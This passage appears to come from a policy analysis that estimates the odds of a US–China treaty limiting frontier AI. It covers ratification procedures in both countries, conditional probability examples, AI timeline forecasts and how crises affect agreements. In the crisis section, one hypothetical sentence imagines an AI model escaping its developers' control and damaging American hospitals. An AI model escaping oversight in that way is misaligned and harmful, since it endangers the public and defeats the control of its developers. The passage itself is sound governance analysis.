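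The second input, 0.75, is the share of signed multilateral treaties that the United States has ratified. A frontier AI treaty might be less likely to be ratified, because senators would hear the objections that Scher and colleagues accept about their own agreement: it would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

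The terms that would persuade China to sign may also be the most likely to lose votes in Washington. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would be less likely to sign a deal that preserved a large American lead, because it would see the deal as a way to keep China behind. If Friedman is right, a forecaster who raises the chance of signature by assuming generous terms for China must also lower the chance of Senate approval.

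### How China ratifies treaties

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties. The committee has about 170 members and normally meets every two months, while the full congress meets once a year. The foreign ministry and any other ministries concerned first send the treaty to the State Council, China's cabinet, which reviews it and submits it to the Standing Committee. Approval requires a majority of all the committee's members. The President then ratifies the treaty based on the committee's decision.

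A 1990 law requires this procedure for political treaties such as alliances, for treaties on borders or extradition, and for any treaty that conflicts with Chinese law or calls for ratification. The State Council can approve many other agreements without the committee. A treaty limiting frontier AI would almost certainly go to the committee, because both governments would expect formal ratification.

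The Communist Party controls the Standing Committee, so a treaty that the party's leaders want should not fail there for lack of votes. This is the main reason the input is as high as 0.90. But the leaders may never ask for a vote. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute China's delays to strategic calculation and to bargaining between the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies. The ministries that regulate AI and promote the industry would probably take part in any bargaining over a frontier AI treaty.

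China has signed too few arms control treaties to give a useful ratification rate. Since the government in Beijing took over China's UN seat in 1971, it has signed three treaties on SIPRI's universal list, the same three that the United States has signed since 1979. It ratified the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in less than seven months and the Chemical Weapons Convention in a little over four years, but it has not ratified the test ban treaty after 30 years. It joined most of the other treaties on the list by accession, which a government normally does only when it is already willing to be bound. Outside arms control, China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has not ratified it either.

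These cases suggest that China often waits for the United States. The Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but China deposited its instrument of ratification only on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. The committee approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, and the two countries joined it together that day. Neither country has ratified the test ban. An input of 0.90 is therefore plausible only because it is conditional on the United States having already approved the treaty. If the Senate had not acted, the chance of Chinese ratification would probably be much lower.

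### Why the probabilities must be conditional

Estimating each step separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong answer, because the same events affect several steps. In an invented example, there is a 50 per cent chance that a serious AI accident alarms both countries. The chance that they sign a treaty is 36 per cent after an accident and 4 per cent without one, an average of 20 per cent. The chance that the Senate approves a signed treaty is 80 per cent after an accident and 30 per cent without one, an average of 55 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives an 11 per cent chance that a treaty is signed and approved, but the correct figure is 15 per cent, because an accident makes both steps more likely.

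Multiplying 0.20 by 0.55 would understate the chance of adoption, because nine tenths of the signed treaties in this example come after an accident, when the Senate is also alarmed. The chance that the Senate approves a signed treaty is therefore 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 75 per cent. With the other two inputs unchanged, the adoption link is about 13 per cent, not 9 per cent.

This also makes a proposal's current unpopularity weaker evidence about its later prospects. Senators who would vote against a frontier AI treaty today might vote for one after the kind of event that would lead a president to sign it.

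### Other kinds of agreement

The table below varies the form of the agreement but keeps the chance of signature at 20 per cent. The inputs are again illustrative. The rows with many required parties assume that China and all 32 members of NATO must ratify, which adds 31 states to the original two.

| Agreement | Washington approves | Beijing ratifies | Remaining conditions | Adoption link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
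| Original example | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 13% |
| Bilateral treaty with no other conditions | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 14% |
| 31 other required parties, each 95% likely to ratify | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 31 other required parties, each 99% likely to ratify | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 10% |
| Executive agreement that both houses of Congress approve | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 14% |
| Executive agreement that needs no vote in Congress | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 16% |

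Avoiding a Senate vote would raise the chance of adoption only from 13 to 16 per cent, because the two countries fail to sign anything in four cases out of five. Even if every step after signature were certain, the chance would be 20 per cent. A long list of required parties lowers the chance by far more, and the table probably understates this effect, since negotiators would also find it harder to agree on a text that 33 governments would sign.

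An executive agreement could still be faster than a treaty. Guest thought there was at least a 40 per cent chance that an agreement of the kind he studied would begin as something less formal than a treaty. However, the 1961 law on arms control might rule out using an executive agreement to limit military AI.

None of these figures includes a deadline for entry into force. Of the 29 treaties since 1945, five (17 per cent) entered into force within a year of being signed or opened for signature. Replacing the last three inputs in the original example with that rate gives a chance of about 3 per cent that a treaty is signed by the end of 2030 and enters into force within a year of signature.

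### Whether past treaties are a fair guide

Leaders choose which treaties to sign, and this is the strongest reason to distrust the rates for signed treaties. A president who expects to lose in the Senate can keep negotiating, choose another form of agreement or drop the idea. The three-quarters rate therefore describes treaties that presidents thought worth signing, most of which were far less ambitious than a limit on frontier AI. A president frightened by an AI accident might sign first and look for votes later. That would make signature more likely than the record suggests, but it might make approval after signature less likely.

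Research on precedents for AI treaties has a similar bias towards success. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) draws lessons from the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate controls on arms exports. All five case studies concern arrangements that states put into operation. The paper mentions START II only in passing, as a treaty that never entered into force because of disagreements between the United States and Russia. These cases can show how working agreements handle inspections or cheating, but not how often states reach such agreements.

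There are also very few close precedents. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the nine treaties with Moscow runs from about 40 to 97 per cent. If the chance of signature stays at 20 per cent and those limits are applied to everything after it, the chance of adoption is between 8 and 19 per cent. Uncertainty about signature matters even more. Varying the chance of signature from 5 to 35 per cent in the original example gives results from 3 to 22 per cent. More research on ratification would narrow the first range but not the second.

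These objections weaken any particular number, but a forecaster has no better starting point than the record. Someone who ignores it must still assume something about the Senate, and is likely to rely on a few memorable cases such as the test ban. Forecasters can also use the record to catch mistakes that intuition can miss. For example, anyone who puts the chance of a ratified treaty by 2030 at 50 per cent must believe that signature is more than 50 per cent likely, even though the two countries have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting weapons.

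### Whether AI will advance faster than ratification

A treaty can also enter into force too late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

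Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has multiplied the rate of progress by 1.7. Several ways of projecting the trend forward give an arrival date for the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028.

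On that timetable, a treaty that moved at the usual pace would be too late. Even if the two countries had a text ready to sign on 1 January 2027, it would enter into force in January 2028 at the median pace for treaties with Moscow, or in August 2028 at the median for universal treaties. Nobody has begun to negotiate a text, so Guest's four years would come before signing.

The forecast is uncertain, and it was published quickly with a warning that it may contain errors. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many sceptics remain unconvinced. If superhuman AI does not arrive until the early 2030s, a treaty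 signed in 2028 could still enter into force first.

However, more time would not necessarily make adoption easier, because smaller facilities can train dangerous systems as chips and algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that once a university laboratory's equipment is enough to train such a system, rivals who do not trust each other can no longer make a deal, because either could hide a few machines. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum monitoring one side needs would rise until the other side could not tolerate it.

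### How a crisis changes the odds

People who expect a treaty to move faster than the record suggests usually expect a crisis first. In the Plan A scenario, repeated shocks convince the American government that it has lost control of the situation, and it turns to China. Treaties have moved quickly after crises before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, the fastest of the universal treaties to enter into force, came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The US Senate quickly approved Finland and Sweden as NATO members after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

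A crisis might also make inspections more acceptable. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow more transparency about AI the more dangerous they think it is. That would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, since a frightened state might accept the risk of inspectors learning its secrets.

But alarm has often failed to produce a quick agreement. In 1946, the year after the atomic bombings of Japan, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal, and neither became a treaty. In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They did not adopt one until May 2025, and they still had to settle an annex before it could open for signature.

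Crises have also stopped treaties, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did with SALT II. A crisis seems to give rivals a reason to cooperate when it makes both fear the same technology, but to make a treaty harder to approve when either side blames the other. An AI accident could have either effect. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and damaged American hospitals, some senators would demand a treaty and others would demand sanctions.

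Consent takes time, and so does preparing the technology to monitor data centres, which Astral Codex Ten reports would take one to two years under Plan A. Governments could shorten the delay after a crisis by starting this work beforehand.

They could also pass domestic laws first. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that Plan A should have included more serious American regulation before the deal with China. He thinks this regulation would be easier to pass and would make the deal more likely. Such rules might also help with ratification, because the treaty would then require fewer new laws, which tend to slow the Senate down.

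### Compliance before entry into force

States can follow a treaty before it binds them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Guest expected frightened governments to do the same with an AI agreement, applying most of it almost as soon as they signed it, and perhaps during the negotiations to show good faith.

If so, the chance of adoption understates what a signed treaty would achieve. In the original example, the treaty has a 20 per cent chance of being signed and a 13 per cent chance of being adopted, which leaves a 7 per cent chance that it is signed but not adopted. In that case, the two governments might still restrain their companies for a time. A full estimate of the treaty's value should include that restraint but not count it as adoption, because either government could end it without breaking the treaty's limits.

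Early restraint would also be harder to maintain with AI than it was with nuclear tests. Each superpower could detect most of the other's larger explosions with its own instruments, and neither needed a private company's cooperation to stop testing. A signatory to an AI treaty would have to restrain competing companies, perhaps before it had the legal power to do so. The other side would not yet have inspectors in those companies' data centres.

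AI companies might cooperate with a treaty. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the petition. The companies' record on their voluntary commitments to the White House is less encouraging.
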